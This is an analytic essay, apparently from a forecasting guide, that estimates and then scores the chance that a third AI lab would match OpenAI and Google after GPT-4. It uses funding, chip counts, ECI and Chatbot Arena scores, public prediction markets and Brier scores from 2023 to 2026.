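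Inflection had the most impressive hardware for its size. It had raised $1.525 billion in total, at a valuation of $4 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks with $1.3 billion funding*. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reported that its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said its 22,000 H100s would provide about three times the computing power behind OpenAI's then-current model.

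Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) reports that the company used 5,000 of those chips and about 10²⁵ operations to train its latest model. According to The Decoder, the next model was to be about ten times larger and come out in roughly six months. If that meant ten times the computation, the full cluster would need about 2.3 times as long as Inflection-2 had taken, assuming the same efficiency. So the plan was physically plausible. But Inflection-2 was still well behind GPT-4 on MMLU, and Inflection had little experience of competing for users. A forecaster might give Inflection a 25% chance of matching OpenAI and Google by 2025.

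**Meta** did not need investors, because its advertising business could pay for the work. It had a cluster of about 16,000 chips by mid-2023, and the press reported that September that it planned to start training in early 2024 on a model to rival GPT-4. But Llama 2 had scored 18 points below GPT-4 on MMLU, which was a large gap to close in one generation. Meta's estimated chance of matching OpenAI and Google is therefore 30%. A forecaster would have raised that estimate after March 2024, when Meta (2024) described clusters of 24,576 chips for training Llama 3 and a plan to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

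Mistral had raised about €385 million in December and had just released Mixtral, but it was less than a year old and had much less money than Anthropic or Inflection. It gets 15%. xAI had just told the US securities regulator that it hoped to raise up to $1 billion, and it had raised about $135 million of that. It gets 10% because it was also new and its model, Grok-1, was well behind GPT-4.

All other developers together get 10%. They include the Chinese labs, which were at a particular disadvantage because the United States had banned selling H100s to Chinese companies. The 10% also covers the possibility that independent tests would confirm Baidu's claim for Ernie 4.0.

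If these six chances were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 80%. If the labs tended to succeed or fail together, it could be as low as 45%, the chance for Anthropic alone. This estimate uses much of the same evidence as the likelihood ratios, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply the two, but it is still a useful check on the result.

### From 56% to 69%

The worked example groups the evidence into three items to limit double counting. Each pair of percentages takes the rows above it as already known:

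| Evidence | Chance if a lab will match GPT-4 | Chance if none will | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1.25 | 56% |
| GPT-4 is expensive and secret, and chips are scarce | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Several contenders have the money and chips for very large training runs | 80% | 40% | 2 | 1.67 | 63% |
| Contenders have experienced staff, and one model is close to GPT-4 in users' votes | 60% | 45% | 1.33 | 2.22 | 69% |

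The first ratio is below 1 because obstacles like these would nearly always be present if no lab was going to succeed. It isn't lower still because several companies could afford $100 million, and labs had matched GPT-3 despite similar but smaller obstacles.

The second gets the largest ratio because a match in 2024 would be hard to imagine without such resources. But Inflection-2 had used an enormous amount of computing power and still fallen short, so the chance of seeing well-equipped contenders in a year when they all fail is as high as 40%.

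The third ratio is modest because the model close to GPT-4 was Claude 1, an older Anthropic model. Money and chips also help a lab attract good staff, so the row above already includes some of the value of good staff.

These percentages are judgments, because nobody can measure them, so a forecaster should check how much the answer depends on them. More pessimistic ratios, such as 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2, give 53%, while optimistic ones, such as 0.8, 3 and 1.5, give 82%. The starting probability matters too. With the original ratios, starting from 50% would give 64%, and starting from 36%, the lowest figure from the rule of succession, would give 50%.

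Double counting evidence distorts the estimate more than any of these choices. For example, splitting the second row into funding, chip orders and training plans and giving each a ratio of 2 would raise the estimate to 90%.

The same evidence supports lower probabilities for the three rules with a moving threshold. Rule (b) requires a third lab to match OpenAI and Google on the same day in 2024. If a lab matched GPT-4 that year, there was perhaps an even chance that it would also match the leaders' best models. Google was about to release Gemini Ultra, and GPT-4 Turbo was already ahead of the original GPT-4 in users' votes, but OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and might not have a successor ready. Halving the 69% chance of matching GPT-4 gives about 35% for rule (b).

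Rule (c) requires a third lab to be level on 31 December 2024. In the earlier example where parity lasted four months on average, the chance of being level on the last day was about 40% of the chance of being level at some point in the year. Applying that share to 35% gives 14%. For rule (d), a second year would let contenders install the chips they had ordered, but it would also let the leaders train larger models. A forecast of 20% includes a small allowance for the contenders' growing resources. These three numbers depend much more on judgment than the 69% does.

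### Inflection's exit

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later found that Microsoft had taken almost the whole team. The deal gave Microsoft a license to use Inflection's technology, and MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* valued the deal at $650 million. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier, but what remained of it turned to selling AI to businesses and was no longer a serious contender.

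Inflection's main problem was too few users rather than weak models, judging by the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The regulator found that Pi, Inflection's chatbot, was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. But Pi had a very small share of chatbot visits in the UK, and Inflection had not managed to substantially increase or sustain its user numbers. Inflection promoted Pi as unusually good at emotional conversation, but rivals could easily copy that feature if customers wanted it. Inflection had been able to buy chips, but it still needed a reason to keep paying for ever larger models.

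A forecaster in December 2023 could not have predicted this deal, but could have allowed for the general risk. Suppose Inflection had a 25% chance of matching GPT-4 if it kept trying, and an 80% chance of continuing long enough. Its overall chance would be 20%. One company's exit has much less effect on the forecast for third labs as a group. If the six chances above are independent, removing Inflection lowers the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 80% to 73%, and the lower limit stays at 45%.

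Inflection's know-how also survived the company's change of direction, because most of its staff went to work for Microsoft. Microsoft is a third lab by the definition used here, so a matching model of its own would have counted. Some forecasters might object that Microsoft was too close to OpenAI to count as a separate competitor, and the CMA treated OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's activities when it reviewed the deal. A forecaster who wants to exclude Microsoft would need to say so in the question.

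### Later counts of models at GPT-4's scale

The cost of training did not stop ten labs besides OpenAI and Google from training models with at least 10²⁵ operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at this scale, from 12 developers. The ten third labs were Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. They included all five of the main contenders from 2023.

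The threshold is a little low, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Inflection-2 had used only about half as much computation as GPT-4, which helps explain why it was behind. Six labs other than OpenAI and Google had trained models with at least as much computation as the GPT-4 estimate: Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, ByteDance and Zhipu.

This spread was about as fast as the earlier one at GPT-3's scale. In Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, the number of known models trained with more than 10²³ operations rose from five by 2020 to 32 by 2022. The number above 10²⁵ went from one, GPT-4, to 33 in a little over two years. The hundredfold higher threshold did not noticeably slow the followers, presumably because they had so much more money to spend.

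Some contenders also needed less money than they had expected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", far less than the $1 billion in the 2023 plan. The two figures may not cover the same things, because a development budget can include experiments, staff and hardware that Anthropic would reuse. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the model used more computation than GPT-4.

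These counts are better evidence about the obstacles than about parity. Epoch AI had to infer the computation behind several models, including Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores. In tests on models with known totals, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates made this way aren't evidence that more computation led to better scores, because they are based on those scores. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that might have been above the threshold.

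Vipra and Korinek's natural-monopoly argument implied that third labs would have more trouble keeping up as training runs grew. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by April 2025, but only two with more than 10²⁶. In Epoch AI's list from a few months later, the only models with estimates above 10²⁶ came from third labs. These were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI had no estimates for several of OpenAI's and Google's newest models, so third labs may not have been ahead in computing power. But at least two of them could afford to train models with far more computing power than GPT-4 used, which is more than a forecaster would have expected from the natural-monopoly argument.

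## What happened, and how the forecasts scored

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, 64 days after the forecast. The model scored slightly above GPT-4 on the ECI and ranked first on Chatbot Arena three weeks later, so a third lab had met the fixed threshold almost ten months before the deadline. The moving threshold was harder to meet. Anthropic matched both leaders for part of 2024, but no third lab matched them on the last day of 2024 or 2025.

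| Rule | Forecast | Answer on the ECI | Was it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) GPT-4's level by the end of 2024 | 69% | Yes, from 4 March 2024 | In March, but not by October |
| (b) Level with both leaders on any day in 2024 | 35% | Yes, from 20 June 2024 | Yes |
| (c) Level with both on 31 December 2024 | 14% | No | No |
| (d) Level with both on 31 December 2025 | 20% | No | Yes |

All ECI scores below come from Epoch AI's late May 2026 snapshot. A result counts as close if either model's interval contains the other model's score.

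### GPT-4's level

Claude 3 Opus scores 126.97 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.96. That one-point difference is well within the error, since GPT-4's interval runs from 121.50 to 133.96. Anthropic's lead over that version of GPT-4 became clear with later models. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, scores 134.37, just above the top of GPT-4's interval.

Chatbot Arena showed the same result. Jeffrey (2024), in *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*, reported that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in the 26 March update, by 1253 points to 1251. At that gap, voters would prefer Opus 50.3% of the time, and Opus was tied with two preview builds of GPT-4 within the margin of error. Both builds were newer than the model named in rule (a). The original GPT-4 had been 51 points behind GPT-4 Turbo in December, so Opus probably beat it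 by more than two points.

At the end of 2023, Simon Willison wondered what OpenAI knew that nobody else did. He changed his mind within ten weeks. On 8 March, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (2024) listed four models from different companies, all released in the previous four weeks, that were near or above GPT-4 on benchmarks: Google's Gemini 1.5, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. Willison did not think all four clearly beat GPT-4. Inflection had released its model on 7 March, twelve days before its founders moved to Microsoft. After Opus took the top spot, Willison wrote in *The king is dead* (2024) that it had taken a year for anyone to catch up.

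By the end of 2024, matching the original GPT-4 was no longer much of a distinction. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counted 18 organisations with models ranked above it on Chatbot Arena, and 70 such models in all. Excluding OpenAI and Google leaves 16 organisations. Four of these, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI, were main contenders in 2023, and Inflection is the only main contender from that year not on the list. Five more are Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, 01.AI and Zhipu AI. The other seven are Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Reka AI, NexusFlow and Princeton University.

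The ECI gives a shorter list, partly because Epoch AI has no score for many of these models. At least seven third labs had a model that scored above 125.96 by the end of the year: Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft. The fixed threshold had also become easy to reach. Willison could run Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which scores 127.53, on a laptop he had bought in 2023.

### A summer level with both leaders

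The moving threshold needs a comparison for each date. This table sets the main third-lab models against the best OpenAI and Google models that were public at the time and have an ECI score:

| Released | Third lab's model | OpenAI's best | Google's best | Level with both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb 2024 | Mistral Large, 121.05 | GPT-4, 125.96 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.78 | No |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.97 | GPT-4, 125.96 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.78 | No, by 0.81 |
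| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | GPT-4o, 128.91 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.28 | Yes |
| 23 Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.05 | GPT-4o, 128.91 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.28 | Yes |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated), 134.37 | o1-mini, 136.68 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.83 | No, by 2.31 |
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.13 | o1, 142.83 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.31 | No |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.86 | o1, 142.83 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.31 | No, by 2.97 |
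| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 142.03 | o1, 142.83 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.39 | No, by 0.80 |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4, 147.43 | o3-pro, 148.13 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.72 | No, by 0.70 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.89 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.21 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.45 | No, by 3.56 |

Google's score for Gemini 1.5 Pro changes because the company replaced the model with new versions, and the May 2024 version scores slightly lower than the February one.

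Claude 3 Opus missed the moving threshold in March only because of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI lists that model as available from 15 February, but Willison's year-end review dates its release to February in one passage and April in another. If ordinary customers could not yet use Gemini 1.5 Pro in March, Opus may have met rule (b) on the day it came out.

The argument is unnecessary because Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, by 1.09 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 2.72. Its lead over GPT-4o is well within the error, so this is a qualified Yes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also passed, by 0.14 points, but only until OpenAI updated GPT-4o two weeks later. Sonnet stayed ahead until 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

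The answer is also Yes on Chatbot Arena, but for a different model at a different time. Claude 3 Opus ranked first there in late March. By 8 May OpenAI was first again, with 1258 points for a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, according to the background to *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the ECI that summer, OpenAI was still first on the Arena. A question that required a match on both measures on the same day might well have resolved No.

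The 35% for rule (b) was too low mainly because OpenAI's next big model took longer than many people expected. Jeffrey thought in March that Anthropic would not keep its lead for long, since leaks suggested that GPT-5 would arrive in the middle of the year. A trader on Manifold's *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality* pointed out that another Manifold market put the chance of a 2024 release for GPT-5 at 80%. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The forecaster had allowed for a delay but had not given it enough weight.

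### o1 and the end of 2024

The answer under rule (c) is a fairly clear No. On 31 December 2024, the best third-lab model on the ECI was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 134.37, and the best model overall was OpenAI's o1, at 142.83. This 8.5-point gap is about as large as the rise from GPT-4 to the updated Sonnet. The two models' intervals overlap a little, since Sonnet's runs up to 142.54 and o1's starts at 139.83, but neither contains the other model's score.

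Anthropic's best score rose by 7.4 points between March and October, but OpenAI got ahead by changing how its models work. Its o1 "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, so more computing power at that stage can produce better results. Willison noted on the last day of the year that Anthropic and Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, while Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released early versions. OpenAI also offered a stronger version, o1 Pro, only to subscribers paying $200 a month. o1 Pro has no ECI score, so the true gap may have been wider.

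Google's best model, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.31, less than a point above Anthropic's. Anthropic had practically matched Google but not OpenAI, so the result would have been close if the question had said "OpenAI *or* Google".

OpenAI opened o1 to ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December and to developers on 17 December. Even on 4 December, before either release, the answer would have been No, though a close one, because Sonnet was 2.3 points behind o1-mini.

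On 5 December the leader on Chatbot Arena was instead a November version of GPT-4o, with 1366 points, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), a later question with almost the same title. OpenAI and Google were tied for first at the end of that year, as recalled by the person who ran the end-of-2025 edition of Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, who mentioned no third lab. The answer under rule (c) is therefore also No when models are ranked by Chatbot Arena votes.

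### Near misses in 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, 46 days after o1. R1 scored three points below o1 but above everything Google had released. It also beat OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, a little over four months after their release. Few forecasters had expected a Chinese lab to do this well. In autumn 2024, the consensus forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 24% chance that a Chinese organisation would rank in the Arena's top three within a year, and one participant put the chance at 4%.

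A third lab twice came within a point of matching both leaders in 2025. In February, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.80 points behind o1. Google raised the score needed to match both leaders in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI raised it again in April with o3.

In July, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.43, higher than o3 (147.27) and the latest Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.72). Someone comparing the companies' standard flagship models would have recorded a match. But on 10 June OpenAI had released o3-pro, a more expensive version that scores 148.13. Whether to count o3-pro made no difference to the forecast, because rule (d) applies only to 31 December. It could have decided a question about any day in 2025, even though the 0.7-point gap between o3-pro and Grok 4 is much smaller than the intervals, which are about ten points wide. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.00, four weeks after Grok 4.

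Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 (149.89) on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (153.72) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) on 11 December. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model from a third lab, therefore ended the year 4.3 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model overall, and 3.6 behind Gemini 3 Pro.

This No is less certain than the one for 2024. Opus 4.5's interval of 147.32 to 157.25 includes all three leaders' scores. But the leaders' intervals all start above 149.89, and Opus 4.5 trails both companies, which would be an odd coincidence if it were really level with them. The answer also depends on the ECI alone.

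### Where votes and benchmarks disagreed

The two measures can give very different results for the same model. In March 2024, the Arena's operators announced that Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family, had reached GPT-4's level by user preference, and it took seventh place. Most benchmarks, however, put it a generation behind GPT-4. It scores 117.57 on the ECI, more than eight points below the original GPT-4 and about the same as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (117.87).

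Experienced users could also rate models too generously. In March, Willison placed Mistral Large "clearly in the same class" as GPT-4, though not quite ahead of it. Mistral Large's ECI score is 121.05, almost five points below the March version of GPT-4 and slightly below the weaker June version.

Cohere's open-weight Command R+ raised the same problem with model versions in April. Willison reported in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that it was beating "one of the GPT-4s", which settles the question under rule (a) only if that was the version the rule requires.

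The measures disagreed in the opposite direction for xAI. In mid-October 2025, Grok 4 was still narrowly the best model on the ECI from any company except OpenAI. But xAI ranked fifth or lower among organisations on Chatbot Arena, according to Good Judgment Open's *Among the best (highest ranked) large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2025).

The two measures also disagree about the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which led the Arena in early December 2024. Epoch AI gives it 129.36, five points less than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most visitors to the Arena ask everyday questions, while benchmarks test skills that many of those visitors never use, such as solving graduate-level science problems, so both measures can be right about different things. They give the same answers for rules (a), (b) and (c), but anyone betting on a particular company or month could have won on one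 measure and lost on the other.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The time-invariant rule's forecast of 56% scores (0.56 − 1)², or 0.19, if the answer is Yes and 0.56², or 0.31, if it is No.

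| Rule | Answer | Score for 56% | Adjusted forecast | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Yes | 0.19 | 69% | 0.10 |
| (b) | Yes | 0.19 | 35% | 0.42 |
| (c) | No | 0.31 | 14% | 0.02 |
| (d) | No | 0.31 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.25 | | 0.14 |

The formula's estimate of 56% scores no better than a coin toss when used for all four rules. The formula estimated only the chance of matching GPT-4, which is rule (a), so the other three rows show how much accuracy is lost when an estimate for one question is applied to another that sounds similar. The evidence about money, chips and people improved the score on rule (a) from 0.19 to 0.10.

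The average of 0.14 depends heavily on the two close calls. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's one-point lead over GPT-4o was an error, the answer to rule (b) becomes No and the average improves to 0.07. If Claude Opus 4.5 was really level with GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the answer to rule (d) becomes Yes and the average worsens to 0.29, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

The estimates for individual labs did badly. They ranged from 45% for Anthropic down to 10% for xAI and 10% for all the smaller contenders and other developers together. By Willison's list, five of the six came true, all but Inflection's, counting the twelve "other developers" as one. The six probabilities add up to only 1.35 expected successes. Their average Brier score is 0.53, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

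The forecast for the group was more accurate because it did not depend on knowing how strong each lab was. The misses also share a cause, which is that 2024 was a good year for catching up, in the sense used in the earlier calculation. A forecaster who had given more weight to the idea that some years are good for catching up would have expected either very few successes or many.

### What other forecasters expected

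Public forecasts from the time are hard to compare with these because most were for slightly different questions. Also, forecasting sites usually display the last figure before a question closed, when participants had far more information than anyone had at the end of 2023.

The nearest equivalent to rule (a) is NMorrison's *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top* (2023), a question about the Chatbot Arena rankings on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. It opened on 23 September 2023 and drew 46 forecasters. Their last combined estimate was that GPT-4 would lose first place on 19 April 2024. Claude 3 Opus took first place on 26 March, 24 days earlier. The closeness of the estimate is less impressive because Opus was probably already out when some of the forecasters last updated their predictions.

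The same caution applies to Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023). The question was whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be available to download before 2025, and 108 forecasters ended at 99%. It resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. That model is also the first open-weight model to score above the original GPT-4 on the ECI.

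A small Manifold market with 22 traders, *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*, also resolved Yes, although the available results did not fully match its terms. The terms required Llama to beat GPT-4's average on three named benchmarks. Llama scored 88.6% against GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU and 96.9% against 96.3% on a set of school science questions. But Meta had not reported a score for the third, HellaSwag, because of possible contamination, meaning that test questions might have leaked into the training data. The terms also specified a prompt containing worked examples, while Llama's scores came from prompts without any. In resolving the market Yes, the creator also cited Llama's higher Arena rating.

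Two Metaculus questions about the end of 2024 are closer to rule (c). Members of Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record, were the judges for Metaculus' *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly available AI model* (2024). The question opened on 14 August, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on the ECI. Its 12 participants ended at 82.4% for OpenAI, 14.2% for Anthropic and 3% for Google, and the judges chose OpenAI. Third labs together had 14.6%, close to the 14% that the worked forecast gave for rule (c), though these forecasters could take o1 into account.

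On the other question, Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab*, 41 forecasters predicted whose public model would have the top MMLU score. By 26 December they gave OpenAI 49.9%, Anthropic 29% and Google 16.7%, which left about 33% for all labs other than OpenAI and Google, including Anthropic. At another point the forecast was closer, with OpenAI at 38.55% and Anthropic at 31.77%. Forecasters were much less sure who would lead on MMLU than who had the most intelligent model, which makes sense because the best models all scored close to the maximum on MMLU.

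Manifold's biggest market on the subject, *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, attracted 769 traders. Its recorded price was 54% at one point before mid-2024, when the title had only the word "surpasses", and 38% around the time the creator added "strongly". The market resolved No, which gives a Brier score of 0.29 at the earlier price and 0.14 at the later one. It is impossible to tell how much of the price drop came from the new word and how much from events.

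The sequel about the end of 2025 had 333 traders and resolved Yes. Its price was 71% in mid-December, according to a listing on Manifold's *Best available language model from an OpenAI competitor by 2026*. Google could count as the competitor, so the result doesn't bear on rule (d). It again shows how much the answer depends on the judge, because on the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was slightly ahead of every competitor that day.

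Good Judgment Open ran two questions on xAI's rank among organisations on Chatbot Arena. In one, *Among the best (highest ranked) large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2024), 41 people forecast xAI's rank on 11 April 2025. Their final combined forecast was 12% for first, 20% for second, 25% for third, 33% for fourth and 10% for fifth or lower. xAI ranked third, as it had in October 2024.

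A question with several possible answers can be scored by adding up the squared errors for all of them, which gives a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The crowd scored 0.74, barely better than the 0.80 it would have scored by putting 20% on each rank. Six months later, 45 forecasters put 95% on "fifth or lower" and were right, for a score of 0.003. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that the second answer was obvious by the closing date, not that the crowd had become better at forecasting.

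Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models for 2024, along with price wars and no lasting advantage for any company. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged all seven of his main predictions for the year "pretty much right on the money". He dated his summary of them 10 March, six days after Claude 3 Opus came out, so they aren't comparable to a forecast made in December. He had, however, developed some of the ideas in essays from 2023.

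Whether his number was right depends on whether it counts model versions or companies. At least 25 model versions released in 2024 score above the original GPT-4 on the ECI, far more than ten, but they come from about nine companies. He was right more broadly that many developers would converge on GPT-4's level.

### How much one outcome can show

Because the answer under rule (a) was Yes, higher forecasts score better, and the best-scoring ones are among the worst-reasoned. Two mistaken methods produced forecasts that scored better than the careful 69%. Averaging the two completed lags and ignoring GPT-4's unfinished one gave 74%, which scores 0.07. Counting the contenders' money, chips and training plans as three separate pieces of evidence gave 90%, which scores 0.01.

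Over many questions, such mistakes would lose. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average Brier score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and the last is due to luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The penalty disappears only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters score best in the long run by giving their honest estimates. If the true chance of a match was 56%, a forecast of 56% would score 0.25 on average, while a forecast of 99% would score 0.43. But the 99% forecast would still have had the better score 56% of the time, including this time.

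It would take many questions to tell two sensible methods apart. Compared with a forecast of 56%, a forecast of 69% scores 0.10 better when the answer is Yes and 0.16 worse when it is No. If 69% is the true chance, the better forecaster's advantage averages only 0.017 per question, while chance moves the difference up or down by about 0.12 each time. The advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 independent questions. The four rules provide fewer than four independent questions, since the same few releases by Anthropic and OpenAI decided most of them.

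A single outcome is stronger evidence about extreme forecasts than about moderate ones. If someone had given a third lab a 2% chance of matching GPT-4 in 2024, the fact that one did would shift the odds against their method by a factor of 28 relative to the 56% forecast. The same outcome shifts the odds by a factor of less than two between forecasts of 69% and 36%, the lowest figure from the rule of succession.

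The date of the match is slightly more informative than the fact that the question resolved Yes. The time-invariant formula gave an 18% chance of a match by 4 March 2024 and a 50% chance by 18 October, so the match came early, but not surprisingly so. It came 11.7 months after GPT-4's release, a lag between Anthropic's 3½ months behind GPT-3.5 and AI21 Labs' 14½ months behind GPT-3. If it had come in the first week of January, or not until 2027, a forecaster would have had more reason to doubt that the earlier lags were a good guide.

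## Estimating the next entry, and how long parity lasts

By December 2026 Anthropic had matched OpenAI and Google, so a forecaster can now ask whether a fourth lab will match all three within twelve months. A match still requires a public model that scores at least as high on the ECI as the leaders' best public models.

The record suggests a roughly 15% chance that a fourth lab will reach parity on at least one day, and a roughly 2% chance that one will be at parity on the last day. A quick calculation from the entries of 2024 and 2025 gives 70%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of which earlier events to count.

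### The standings in 2026

In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, which run to mid-August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.48 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71. The table shows each other developer's best model. Its last column gives the time between a leader first scoring at least that high and the follower releasing its model.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind Fable 5 | Lag at release |
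|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5.4 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 6.1 | 4.9 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 6.3 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.18 | 7.3 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 7.3 | 5.9 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.51 | 20.0 | 16.3 months |
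| Amazon | Nova Pro | 123.85 | 38.6 | 20.7 months |

Amazon's row is a poor guide to its current position because it is based on Nova Pro, which dates from December 2024. Mistral, a main contender in 2023, has fallen far behind. The other five candidates for fourth lab are within about two points of each other. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up that few people would have listed as a contender in 2023, scores highest among them.

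Google, though one of the three leaders, was behind Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI and Meta on 12 August, the day before it released Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its best model then was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 154.61. A question requiring a match with any one of the three leaders would have resolved Yes in July, while one requiring a match with all three was still five points short.

The race was closer on a second index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines benchmark results into its Intelligence Index, scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 in mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 at 57, Grok 4.5 at 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 51. Six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

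The leaders then released stronger models. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the index's top two models. Google recovered too, and its Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index until Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 drops to 62, level with its rivals, when users choose the next setting below the maximum.

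Kimi K3's 57 in July and Fable 5.2's 65 in November aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in between. Under one intermediate version, Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53. The ECI has a milder form of the same problem. Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for it on 4 November, so the 174 may not be strictly comparable with the August scores.

Specialized tests can reorder the field. *DAYJOB* tests tax work and comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on a grading rubric. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 5%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2%. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored zero. One narrow test with such low scores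 can't settle which labs are at parity, but it suggests that Moonshot's strong position on the general indexes may not extend to every kind of work.

### Turning points into months

The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the models before that. To convert a gap into time, divide by the yearly rate and multiply by twelve:

months behind = 12 × gap ÷ points per year

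When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, it was 5.15 points behind Claude Fable 5, which converts to a lag of 4.4 months. Comparing release dates gives the same lag, as OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model with a higher score than Kimi K3, on 5 March.

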